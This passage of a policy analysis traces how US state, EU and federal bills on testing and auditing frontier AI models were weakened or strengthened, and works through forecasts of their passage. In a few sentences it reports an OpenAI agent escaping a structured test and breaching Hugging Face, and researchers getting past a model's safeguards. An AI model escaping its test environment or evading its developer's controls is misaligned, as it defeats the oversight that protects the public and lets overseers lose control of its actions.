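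The legislators lost the ban on unsafe releases, and the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. A revenue test also replaced their definition of large developers, which was based on compute spending. City & State points out that the old definition would have covered well-funded companies with little revenue, including some in China. The change helps such companies more than it helps OpenAI or Google.

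These changes moved the RAISE Act down the testing ladder and then partway back up. The bill was introduced at level 3 because it required an audit. It passed at level 1 because it required developers to publish a safety protocol and keep their test results, but not to disclose the results to anyone. The final act is at level 2 because large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments. Judged by the ladder alone, the governor's negotiations made the bill stricter, although they removed its most demanding duty.

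### Illinois: SB 315

In Illinois, two of the companies that the law would cover openly took part in the negotiations. OpenAI and Anthropic both hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital, according to *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026). Senator Mary Edly-Allen first sponsored a Senate version of House Bill 4705, a stricter proposal that also required child protection plans for chatbots, but switched to SB 315 after negotiators identified what she called "red lines". She did not say whose they were, but Anthropic had supported the stricter bill.

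When Edly-Allen announced SB 315 in May 2026, the bill required an annual audit. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports the objections to it. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, complained that nothing in the text would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards.

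Kudon's cost argument is weak, because the audit applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million. He is right that more companies will pass that threshold as AI grows, but companies that large can afford legal advice. Curran and TechNet had a better point, and the sponsors responded with amendments that specified who could perform an audit, what it should contain and how the auditor should protect proprietary information. The amendments also delayed the audits from 2027 to 2028, required large developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees, and clarified that the bill created no civil liability.

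Schweikert attributes these amendments to recommendations and requests from Anthropic, Secure AI, the state emergency management agency and Senate Republicans, but does not say who proposed each change. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes the technology lobby's opposition as fierce, but says Anthropic and OpenAI did not join it. SB 315 therefore stayed at level 3, but with a later start date.

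The audit may have survived for several reasons. The companies that would have to pay for it supported the bill, whereas in California only Anthropic had done so publicly. The delay gave auditors time to prepare, and Representative Daniel Didech said small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. Mythos had also made legislators more aware of the risks a month earlier. With only one such law, it isn't possible to tell which of these reasons mattered most.

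### The EU's Code of Practice

Companies and drafters also disagreed about outside evaluation in the EU's Code of Practice. The AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models but lets providers do their own. CSIS reports that the Code's drafters wanted outside evaluators and that companies objected, saying this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on reducing technical risks, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final Code keeps outside evaluation but allows exceptions.

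The companies had a legal argument in Brussels because a code meant to help providers comply with a statute can't easily demand more than the statute does. They lacked that argument in the American states, where legislatures can impose any duty within constitutional limits. EU member states were also reluctant from the outset to impose duties on frontier developers, according to CSIS. The EU stays at level 2 on the ladder because the Code is voluntary.

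CSIS describes the European and American rules as a "coevolution" because the same companies, experts and civil society groups worked on many of them. Bengio supported SB 1047 before he joined the work on the Code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani helped write both the Code and the report that shaped SB 53. This overlap makes it hard to say who influenced whom, and it means that five negotiations over audits provide less evidence than five unrelated ones would.

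### Reverse federalism and Anthropic's draft bill

After SB 315 passed, OpenAI presented its support for state laws as a national strategy. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called the approach "reverse federalism", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The idea is that if large states pass nearly identical laws, companies will follow them everywhere, and Congress can later turn them into a federal law. Rebecca Kern, a journalist who covers the subject, expects such a federal bill to face less industry resistance because OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the state laws it would copy.

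The strategy could push stringency in either direction. A state with no frontier law can adopt a tested text that large developers already accept, which makes level 2 easier to reach. But a sponsor who wants to go further has to explain why the state should break the pattern. Kudon objected to the Illinois audit on these grounds, saying it violated a principle that three states would follow the same framework. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, asked whether modest standards would lead to stronger ones or become "locked in as the long-term norm". Illinois has provided some evidence that they would lead to stronger ones. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that OpenAI endorsed the shared framework even though Illinois had added the audit to it.

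Anthropic has drafted a federal bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report of 16 October 2026 on its contents. The bill would require developers to test their frontier models and publish the findings. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its models. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

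The bill would allow the government to block a model in four steps:

1. An evaluator finds a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
2. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.
3. The evaluator informs the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
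4. The department can ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model.

The numbers match those in the state acts, but the word "imminent" makes the test much harder to meet. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk. Suppose evaluators find that a model could help a skilled person make a dangerous pathogen, but nobody is known to be trying to make one. That risk is probably material, but a judge could reasonably decide that it isn't imminent.

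The draft also forbids any other federal department or official from suspending a model. This would probably make it harder for the government to force a suspension like the one in June 2026, when it made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The draft would override certain state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

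Anthropic's position has been fairly consistent since 2024, when it objected to broad powers to act before harm occurs and suggested that more prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years. The evaluations would raise federal law from level 0 to level 3. They would be more demanding than the Illinois audit because evaluators would examine the models themselves. The bill reaches level 5 only if a power to block counts when officials must go to court to use it. By that definition, the RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 was also at level 5.

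### Does money decide the outcome?

Companies have spent heavily on AI politics, including on elections. For example, the San Francisco Public Press reports that Meta launched a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, to resist AI regulation. This spending alone does not show that the richest side writes the law.

The best-known study of American lobbying, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. It followed 98 issues on which groups were lobbying in Washington. Policy did not change on most of them, which favoured whoever was defending the existing rules. Wealthy groups also often had wealthy opponents or allies with little money, so the two sides' resources differed less than a comparison of individual lobbyists would suggest.

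The history of AI bills partly fits this pattern. Opponents of SB 1047 wanted to keep the status quo, in which there was no such law, and they won. The industry tried to change the status quo by barring states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the CCIA had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast. Companies also took opposite sides on SB 53 and SB 315.

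However, a forecast of stringency depends on more than whether policy changes. A study that counted only enactments would record SB 53 and the RAISE Act as defeats for their opponents, yet both ended with maximum first fines a tenth of the earlier figure and no audit requirement. Lobbying probably influences the details of a law more than whether it passes, because few voters notice the difference between reporting all thefts of model weights and reporting only those that injure someone.

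Spending totals are also hard to use in a forecast. A company spends most when it fears losing, so a large budget may mean that a strict bill has a good chance of passing. And a lobbyist's total usually covers copyright, data centres, government contracts and many other issues, with no separate figure for testing rules.

### Weaker rules or workable ones

Critics see these changes as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests at the public's expense. Others see companies supplying knowledge that legislators lack. Senator Scott Wiener's office takes a version of the second view, saying that SB 53 turns developers' voluntary commitments into law and creates a level playing field. Anthropic similarly argued in its letter that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so legislators should require companies to have a plan without prescribing its contents.

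Each account is right about some edits. One way to tell which account fits an edit is to ask whether the original duty was hard to carry out. Nobody can list every test before a model exists, so moving that requirement from before training to before deployment made SB 1047 more workable. Defining who counts as an auditor also made SB 315 more workable, and arguably made its audit stricter.

Practical difficulty doesn't explain limiting reports of stolen weights to cases of death or injury, although a company might fear bad publicity or a leak. A developer that discovers a theft can report it in a paragraph, and it may not learn for months whether anyone was hurt. Cutting the maximum fine to $1 million doesn't make compliance easier either.

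The RAISE Act's ban is a harder case because "unreasonable risk" has no agreed measure for frontier models, so a developer could not know in advance whether a court would agree with its judgement. But courts apply standards of reasonableness to other dangerous products, and the ban already covered only mass casualties or damage of at least $1 billion. Legislators could have narrowed it further to imminent risks, as Anthropic's draft does, instead of deleting it.

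A workable rule can still be weak if it requires only what leading companies already do. Those companies have good reason to support such a rule. It mainly affects competitors that do less, and any leading company that later wants to abandon its own practices. A duty that large developers already perform is therefore more likely to survive negotiations than one that none of them performs.

### From introduced text to enacted text

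To use this history to adjust a forecast, an analyst needs to know how strict each bill was at comparable stages. The table leaves out powers that officials could use only through a court.

| Bill | Early level | Level when the bill reached the governor | Level in the final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 3, before August 2024 | 3 | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | 3, July 2025 | 2 | 2 |
| RAISE Act | 3, March 2025 | 1 | 2 |
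| SB 315 | 3, May 2026 | 3 | 3, from 2028 |

The three bills that became law lost an average of two thirds of a level. This figure depends on which draft of each bill is used as the starting point. SB 53 had no audit requirement when Wiener introduced it, so only an analyst who starts from the July version would record the loss of one. Always starting from the same stage, such as the text at its first committee vote, would prevent analysts from picking the strictest draft after the fact.

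An audit requirement survived in one of the three cases in which a bill became law. If every survival rate is assumed to be equally likely at the outset, that result gives an average estimate of 40 percent, with an 80 percent range of about 14 to 68 percent. The cases are related, however, because many of the same companies and trade groups worked on all of them. Treating California and New York as a single case for this reason leaves one survival in two, which raises the estimate to 50 percent and widens the range to about 20 to 80 percent.

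Michigan's House Bill 4668 has an audit requirement and is far from final approval. If the bill has a 20 percent chance of becoming law in some form by the end of 2028, a 40 percent survival rate for the audit requirement puts the chance of a Michigan audit law at 8 percent. The range for the survival rate puts it between 3 and 14 percent. An analyst could defend a higher estimate, because large developers will already be paying for an audit in Illinois and may not mind showing the same report to a second state.

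The 20 percent must be the chance that the bill passes in any form. Many analysts instead estimate the chance that the current text passes, and sponsors often remove a duty because keeping it would sink the bill. Suppose a bill has a 10 percent chance of passing with an audit requirement and a 30 percent chance without one, and the sponsors are 60 percent likely to remove the requirement. The bill's overall chance is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30, or 22 percent, but the chance that the audit requirement becomes law is only 0.4 × 10, or 4 percent. Multiplying 30 percent by the requirement's 40 percent chance of survival would give 12 percent, three times the correct figure.

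Negotiators add duties as well as remove them. In New York they added an oversight office with the power to write further rules, and in Illinois they added disclosure statements and fees. An analyst who assumes that every bill becomes less strict after it is introduced would miss these additions. The New York office could eventually require more than the clauses that legislators gave up to get it.

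The positions of the companies and the governor probably predict the adopted rules better than the average of three bills does. A bill that requires an audit should be more likely to survive when the developers that would pay for the audit testify in favour of it, as they did in Illinois. When a governor has already vetoed a similar bill or has asked for another state's wording, the final text will probably stay close to what that governor has accepted elsewhere.

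## What decides whether a US federal law can pass?

A federal bill regulating frontier AI developers has to satisfy more people than Illinois's SB 315 did, and from January 2027 those people will come from opposing parties. SB 315 needed majorities in two chambers and the signature of a governor from the majority party. In Congress, committee chairs decide whether to take up a bill, and party leaders decide whether it reaches a vote. Most bills then need a simple majority in the House and 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto any bill that passes.

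### The votes in the new Congress

On 1 December 2026, Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 56 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, with three House seats still unsettled. The Senate figure matters most because a minority of senators can hold up a bill by refusing to end debate on it (a filibuster), and ending debate takes 60 votes. The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat supports the bill.

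| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

House Democrats could pass a bill even if 41 of them voted against it. In the Senate, Democrats need votes from four of the 44 Republicans, or 9 percent. To override a veto, they would need a quarter of Republican senators and about 18 percent of House Republicans, who would be voting against a president of their own party.

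A bill can pass the House almost unanimously and still be blocked in the Senate. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on who pays for the grid upgrades that large data centres need. Senate Democrats, then in the minority, blocked it on a vote of 57 to 43, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). From January, Republicans will be able to block bills the same way with three votes to spare. Budget bills cannot be filibustered, but they have to concern taxes and spending, so a duty to test AI models would probably not qualify.

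Democrats will at least control what comes up for a vote. Hakeem Jeffries is set to become Speaker of the House, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to chair it. But committees compete with each other. Jeffries has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, and Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

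Bills still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January expire, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. If Congress is in session, a bill that the president neither signs nor vetoes within ten days, not counting Sundays, becomes law. If Congress has adjourned, the bill dies, which is a risk for bills passed in the last days of December.

### A voluntary order and a first draft

In early 2026 the White House was fighting binding rules even in Republican states. In February it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican's bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In March the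 administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws.

After Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April, officials drafted an executive order on testing frontier models. Trump called off a planned signing because he thought the order might burden companies, then signed a version on 2 June that cut the government's early access to 30 days. The order places duties only on federal agencies. It gave them about two months to design a classified test of cyber capabilities to determine which models are "covered", and a voluntary arrangement for companies to hand over those models before release. The order expressly rules out a licensing requirement.

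David Sacks, who has advised Trump on technology, tried to stop the order but accepted it after the cut to 30 days. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same administration, still opposed it. He thought it laid the groundwork for licensing and objected that researchers could not know whether a classified threshold covered the model they were training. A developer that wants government contracts may feel unable to refuse the review, but the review is legally voluntary, so the order stays at level 0 on the testing ladder.

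Two days after the signing, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its frontier provisions resembled those in the state acts. Developers would have to disclose information about their models and obtain a form of third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Penalties would reach $1 million a day. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

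The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies. The draft was 269 pages long and covered subjects from worker training to cybersecurity. Saxena reports that it would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill. Obernolte and Trahan therefore split it up and put the safety rules in a separate bill.

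### The FRONTIER Act

They introduced that bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out three tiers of duties, each added to the one before:

- Any company that trains a model above 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new one, and must report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.
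- A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an annual compliance audit.
- A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation.

The verification organisation has a harder job than an Illinois auditor because it must judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill leaves the choice of methods to the organisations and the department that licenses them.

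In some respects the bill is stricter than the state acts. It would require an audit of a start-up with $100 million of revenue and $2 billion of spending over three years, which Illinois exempts. It also makes theft of a model's weights reportable even if nobody is hurt, whereas legislators added harm as a condition to SB 53 in its last weeks.

The Commerce Department could also stop a model in an emergency, by the following steps:

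1. A verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk tells the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may also act without such a referral.
2. The Secretary may issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days.
3. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. Renewing it takes a fresh finding.
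4. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

A company that defies an order risks a penalty of up to $10 million a day. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department acts first and a court reviews the decision afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft bill would require the department to persuade a judge before acting. The difference matters a great deal if the model is about to be released.

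The emergency section would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. It is arguable whether the section would have prevented the export controls of June 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify in real time which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended access for everyone. A future administration could say that it was controlling exports, not responding to an imminent catastrophe.

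The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the department raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better algorithms let a company build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, only Congress could bring it under the law. Frameworks and first audits would be due a year after enactment, so anyone forecasting that federal law will require audits on 31 December 2028 must expect a bill like this one to become law by the end of 2027.

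### From the Hugging Face breach to the elections

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agent had breached Hugging Face, two days before Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

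The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. In the breach, an agent escaped from a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an AI bill in September. It would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators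 had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests, and they had not published a text.

The White House again relied on voluntary measures on 29 September, when Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce those promises. Tam's *United States* groups the accord with the June order as voluntary, industry-led safeguards. Such an accord can hinder legislation, because a senator can argue that companies are already doing what a bill would require. It can also help, because companies that have accepted auditors in principle find it harder to call an audit requirement unworkable.

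Cantwell, who was not part of the Senate talks, published her own principles on 7 October. Under them, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, would set standards for frontier models. Government and outside testers would test those models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Cantwell's party was in the minority at the time but won the Senate four weeks later.

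The elections also changed the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version and promised that the full text would follow, Targeted News Service reported. The new version would let stricter state laws stand. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, it would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

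### The proposals compared

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The table shows where the main federal proposals stood on the testing ladder in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Stage | Main duties and powers | Level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
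| FRONTIER Act, July | Introduced; in committee | Compliance audits; licensed verifiers for the largest companies; emergency suspension | 3, or 5 with emergency orders | U.S. House of Representatives |
| FRONTIER Act, November | Summary only | Wider incident reports; audits of AI systems that build AI; stricter state laws survive | At least 3 | Lau and colleagues |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Talks; no text | Duty of care; government may block unsafe models | 5, if the power survives | Stan |
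| Cantwell's principles | No text | Federal standards; continuous government and outside testing; audits | 4 | Roll Call |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced; in committee | Ability to shut down; incident reports; shutdown orders | 0 | Broadband Breakfast |
| Casar and Sanders | Proposed | Permanent ban on superintelligent AI | Beyond the ladder | Common Dreams |

The Kill Switch Act scores level 0 on testing, despite penalties of $20 million a day, because it requires no test and its orders apply to systems already available. The EU's power to seek the withdrawal of a released model did not raise its score either. On the scale for incident reports, Lieu's bill would reach level 2. Cantwell's principles reach level 4 only if the government's testing starts before release, which the word "continuous" suggests but does not guarantee.

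The proposals with the highest scores are among the vaguest. Negotiations removed or delayed audits in all three state bills that became law, and a power to block releases will face at least as much resistance once someone has to define it. An analyst should therefore discount the Senate talks more heavily than the FRONTIER Act, which already specifies who may issue an order, on what finding and for how long.

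### The preemption bargain

Every serious federal bill has to settle what happens to the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. In the usual bargain, companies get a single national rule instead of many state ones, and safety advocates get binding federal duties, which don't exist now. Neither side has much reason to give the other what it wants without getting something in return. In 2025 the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws that offered no federal duties in exchange.

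The June draft's three-year preemption of state laws drew strong opposition. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation had already bought advertisements against Trahan, calling preemption a "generational mistake". In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that companies would use the clause in court against other state laws. Accounts of the draft's effect on state laws also conflicted. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override laws such as Illinois's, but Trahan's office, which was surely in a better position to know, said it would "federalize" the three states' frontier acts.

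The July bill narrowed the clause. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. After the change, Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June clause, backed the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

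This still limited how strict the rules for companies could be. Under the new Congress, federal law would be at level 3, California would move up from level 2, and no state could go to level 4. Trahan's November version sets a minimum instead. States with no law or a weaker one would follow the federal rule, and states with stricter laws would keep them.

A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, attracts Democrats but loses support from Republicans and companies. Lieu, who becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. Cruz wants a federal standard that deals with the "patchwork" of state laws, and a floor would leave much of that patchwork in place. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, told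 a panel on 1 December that the real question was whether the country would have a harmonised approach.

A floor therefore makes the bill more likely to pass the House but may make it less likely to become law. As an invented example, if a ceiling bill has a 50 percent chance of passing the new House and a 30 percent chance of then getting through the Senate and past the president, its overall chance is 15 percent. If a floor raises the House chance to 90 percent but cuts the later chance to 12 percent, the overall chance falls to about 11 percent. Sponsors who want a large House majority can therefore be tempted to choose a version that is less likely to become law.

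A federal floor also requires someone to decide which law is stricter. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this question about the November summary. The Illinois act and the July bill both require annual audits. The federal audit would cover companies with little revenue, which the Illinois audit does not, and federal fines would accrue daily. But the Illinois act requires disclosure statements with ownership details that the federal summary does not mention. A court comparing the two laws as wholes would have to decide how much weight to give each requirement, as an analyst does when building an index. If it compared them one requirement at a time, companies could end up following a mixture of both.

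Congress could compromise between the two positions by setting a ceiling that expires, as the June draft did, although Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". It could also set a ceiling on audits and incident reports but leave states free to require tests. Analysts should watch for such compromises, because a bill that needs Republican senators will probably not keep a pure floor.

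### Did the incidents change votes?

The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy windows" for short periods when an unusual law can pass. A window opens when people recognise a problem, a proposal is already drafted and the political mood is favourable. It closes when attention moves elsewhere. The American drug law of 1938, which followed a mass poisoning, fits this account.

The first two conditions were met in the summer of 2026. The breach at Hugging Face gave the FRONTIER Act's sponsors an argument for the bill but did not prompt it, since the draft dates from June, seven weeks before the bill was introduced. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored it, called the breach "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

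Earlier in 2026 Cantwell co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards, but her October principles call for mandatory testing and list agents that escape secure test environments among the risks the standards should address. In November House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus, which has more than two dozen members and plans to respond quickly when systems malfunction.

There is much less evidence on votes. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, three from each party. The same six representatives released the June draft, so the breach had added no sponsors when the bill was introduced. No frontier-safety bill reached the floor of either chamber between July and the elections. In September, 107 House Democrats, roughly half of the party's members in the House, asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Rep.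 Lori Trahan's office described a push that same day as bipartisan in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

Signing a letter is easy, and most of the signers already belonged to the party that favours regulation. The lack of votes is partly explained by the House being away for much of the period. But Cruz also cancelled a committee session on AI bills before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. The incidents changed what members of Congress said and what some of them proposed. Because no vote has been held, it is unknown whether the incidents also changed how anyone would vote.

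Polls suggest that the public mood favours AI legislation, but they are weak evidence of support for testing rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about electricity bills would give the same answer as one worried about biological weapons. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. These results give members of Congress a strong reason to act on data centres, but for frontier models they show only that AI can lose members votes.

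Four months after the White House denounced his AI bill, Fiefia, a Republican, beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. This is a small test of whether opposing the White House on AI hurts a Republican. Many things affect a primary, so the result doesn't prove that the bill helped him, but it shows that the dispute did not ruin his candidacy.

Fiefia, Schruers and Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC disagree about preemption, but none of them expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers did expect some federal movement. Their shared forecast is stronger evidence than the same forecast from allies would be, but a law could still pass in 2028.

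### Signs that should move a forecast

The president's position affects almost every other step, because Republican senators are more likely to provide the four missing votes for a bill he supports. An analyst who estimates each step separately can miss this. The numbers in the next table are again invented, including the 30 percent chance that Trump backs a frontier-safety bill in 2027 or 2028.

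| | House passes it | 60 senators agree | Signed, or veto overridden | Becomes law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump backs a bill (30%) | 80% | 70% | 95% | 53% |
| Trump does not (70%) | 65% | 15% | 25% | 2% |

The overall chance is 0.3 × 53 + 0.7 × 2, or roughly 18 percent. Averaging each column first gives 70, 32 and 46 percent, which multiply to only 10 percent. Nearly all of the 18 percent comes from the first row, so the forecast should rise steeply if the White House publishes a statement supporting a particular bill, and fall to almost nothing if it credibly threatens a veto.

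The next evidence will come from committee votes. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December, but Trahan was still rewriting the bill in late November. Democrats will control the Energy and Commerce Committee in the new House, so a favourable vote there would be stronger evidence that a bill can pass if some Republicans also supported it. In the Senate, it will matter whether Cruz, who is likely to become the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, works with Cantwell or against her.

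A long list of Democratic cosponsors adds almost no information beyond the seat count. A Republican cosponsor in the Senate is much more informative. Four of them would remove the main obstacle if they also promised to vote to end debate, which is a separate decision from supporting the bill. If Obernolte takes his name off the FRONTIER Act, the estimated chance of passage should fall, because he is the Republican whose backing makes it easiest for others to join.

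The annual defence bill is the most likely shortcut for passing AI rules. Congress almost always passes it, and a provision inside it needs no separate vote to end a filibuster. In late 2026, members of both parties were trying to add limits on AI chip exports to the bill, with support from both parties' leaders in the House. Success would show that party leaders are willing to put contested AI provisions in a bill that has to pass, but it would be weak evidence that the FRONTIER Act will pass, because chip limits are not testing rules. An audit or incident-reporting duty that appears in the final text negotiated by the two chambers would have a far better chance of becoming law than an ordinary bill.

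When presidents sign a law, they sometimes issue a signing statement, which explains how they will interpret the law and may declare parts of it unconstitutional. If a statement treated the Commerce Department's emergency powers as optional, the law would still rate level 5 on the testing ladder because its text would be unchanged. But an analyst estimating the chance that anyone will use those powers before January 2029 should lower the estimate the same day.

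## How much of an adopted rule is finally enforced?

A forecast that "Congress will regulate frontier AI" can treat four events as one, though each affects what developers have to do: legislators or officials adopt a rule, it takes effect on the planned date, an authority applies it to a developer, and it survives lawsuits, revocation and repeal. Forecasting platforms mostly ask about adoption, because a vote or a signature is easy to check.

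In an invented example, an analyst gives a testing rule a 40 percent chance of adoption, a 60 percent chance of taking effect on time if adopted, and a 50 percent chance of real enforcement if it takes effect on time. The chance that all three happen is 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.50, or 12 percent. A risk model that used the 40 percent figure would overstate that chance more than threefold. The analyst could also split the 50 percent, for instance into an 80 percent chance that the rule survives challenge and a 62.5 percent chance that officials apply it if it does.

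A rule that starts late may still be enforced before the forecast's end date. If the chance of that is 30 percent, it adds 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.30, or about 5 percentage points, for a total of 17 percent. The analyst also has to estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier events happened. A bill that passes narrowly over fierce opposition is more likely to face a lawsuit, so the analyst can't estimate its chance of surviving from laws that nobody contested.

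### A compute-reporting rule that never became final

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information about large training runs and computing clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, issued a mandatory survey in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. That September it proposed a standing duty to replace the one-off survey. The draft, in the Federal Register (2024), had two triggers:

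- a training run that uses more than 10^26 operations;
- a computing cluster with connections faster than 300 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second.

A cluster at that limit would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed, or 29 days at 40 percent of that speed. Under the second trigger, the government would therefore have learned who could complete a reportable run in about a month, even if they had no plans for one.

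Companies would have notified BIS every quarter of anything they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions about training plans, the security of model weights and red-teaming results, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The reporting workload is therefore a poor explanation for what happened next.

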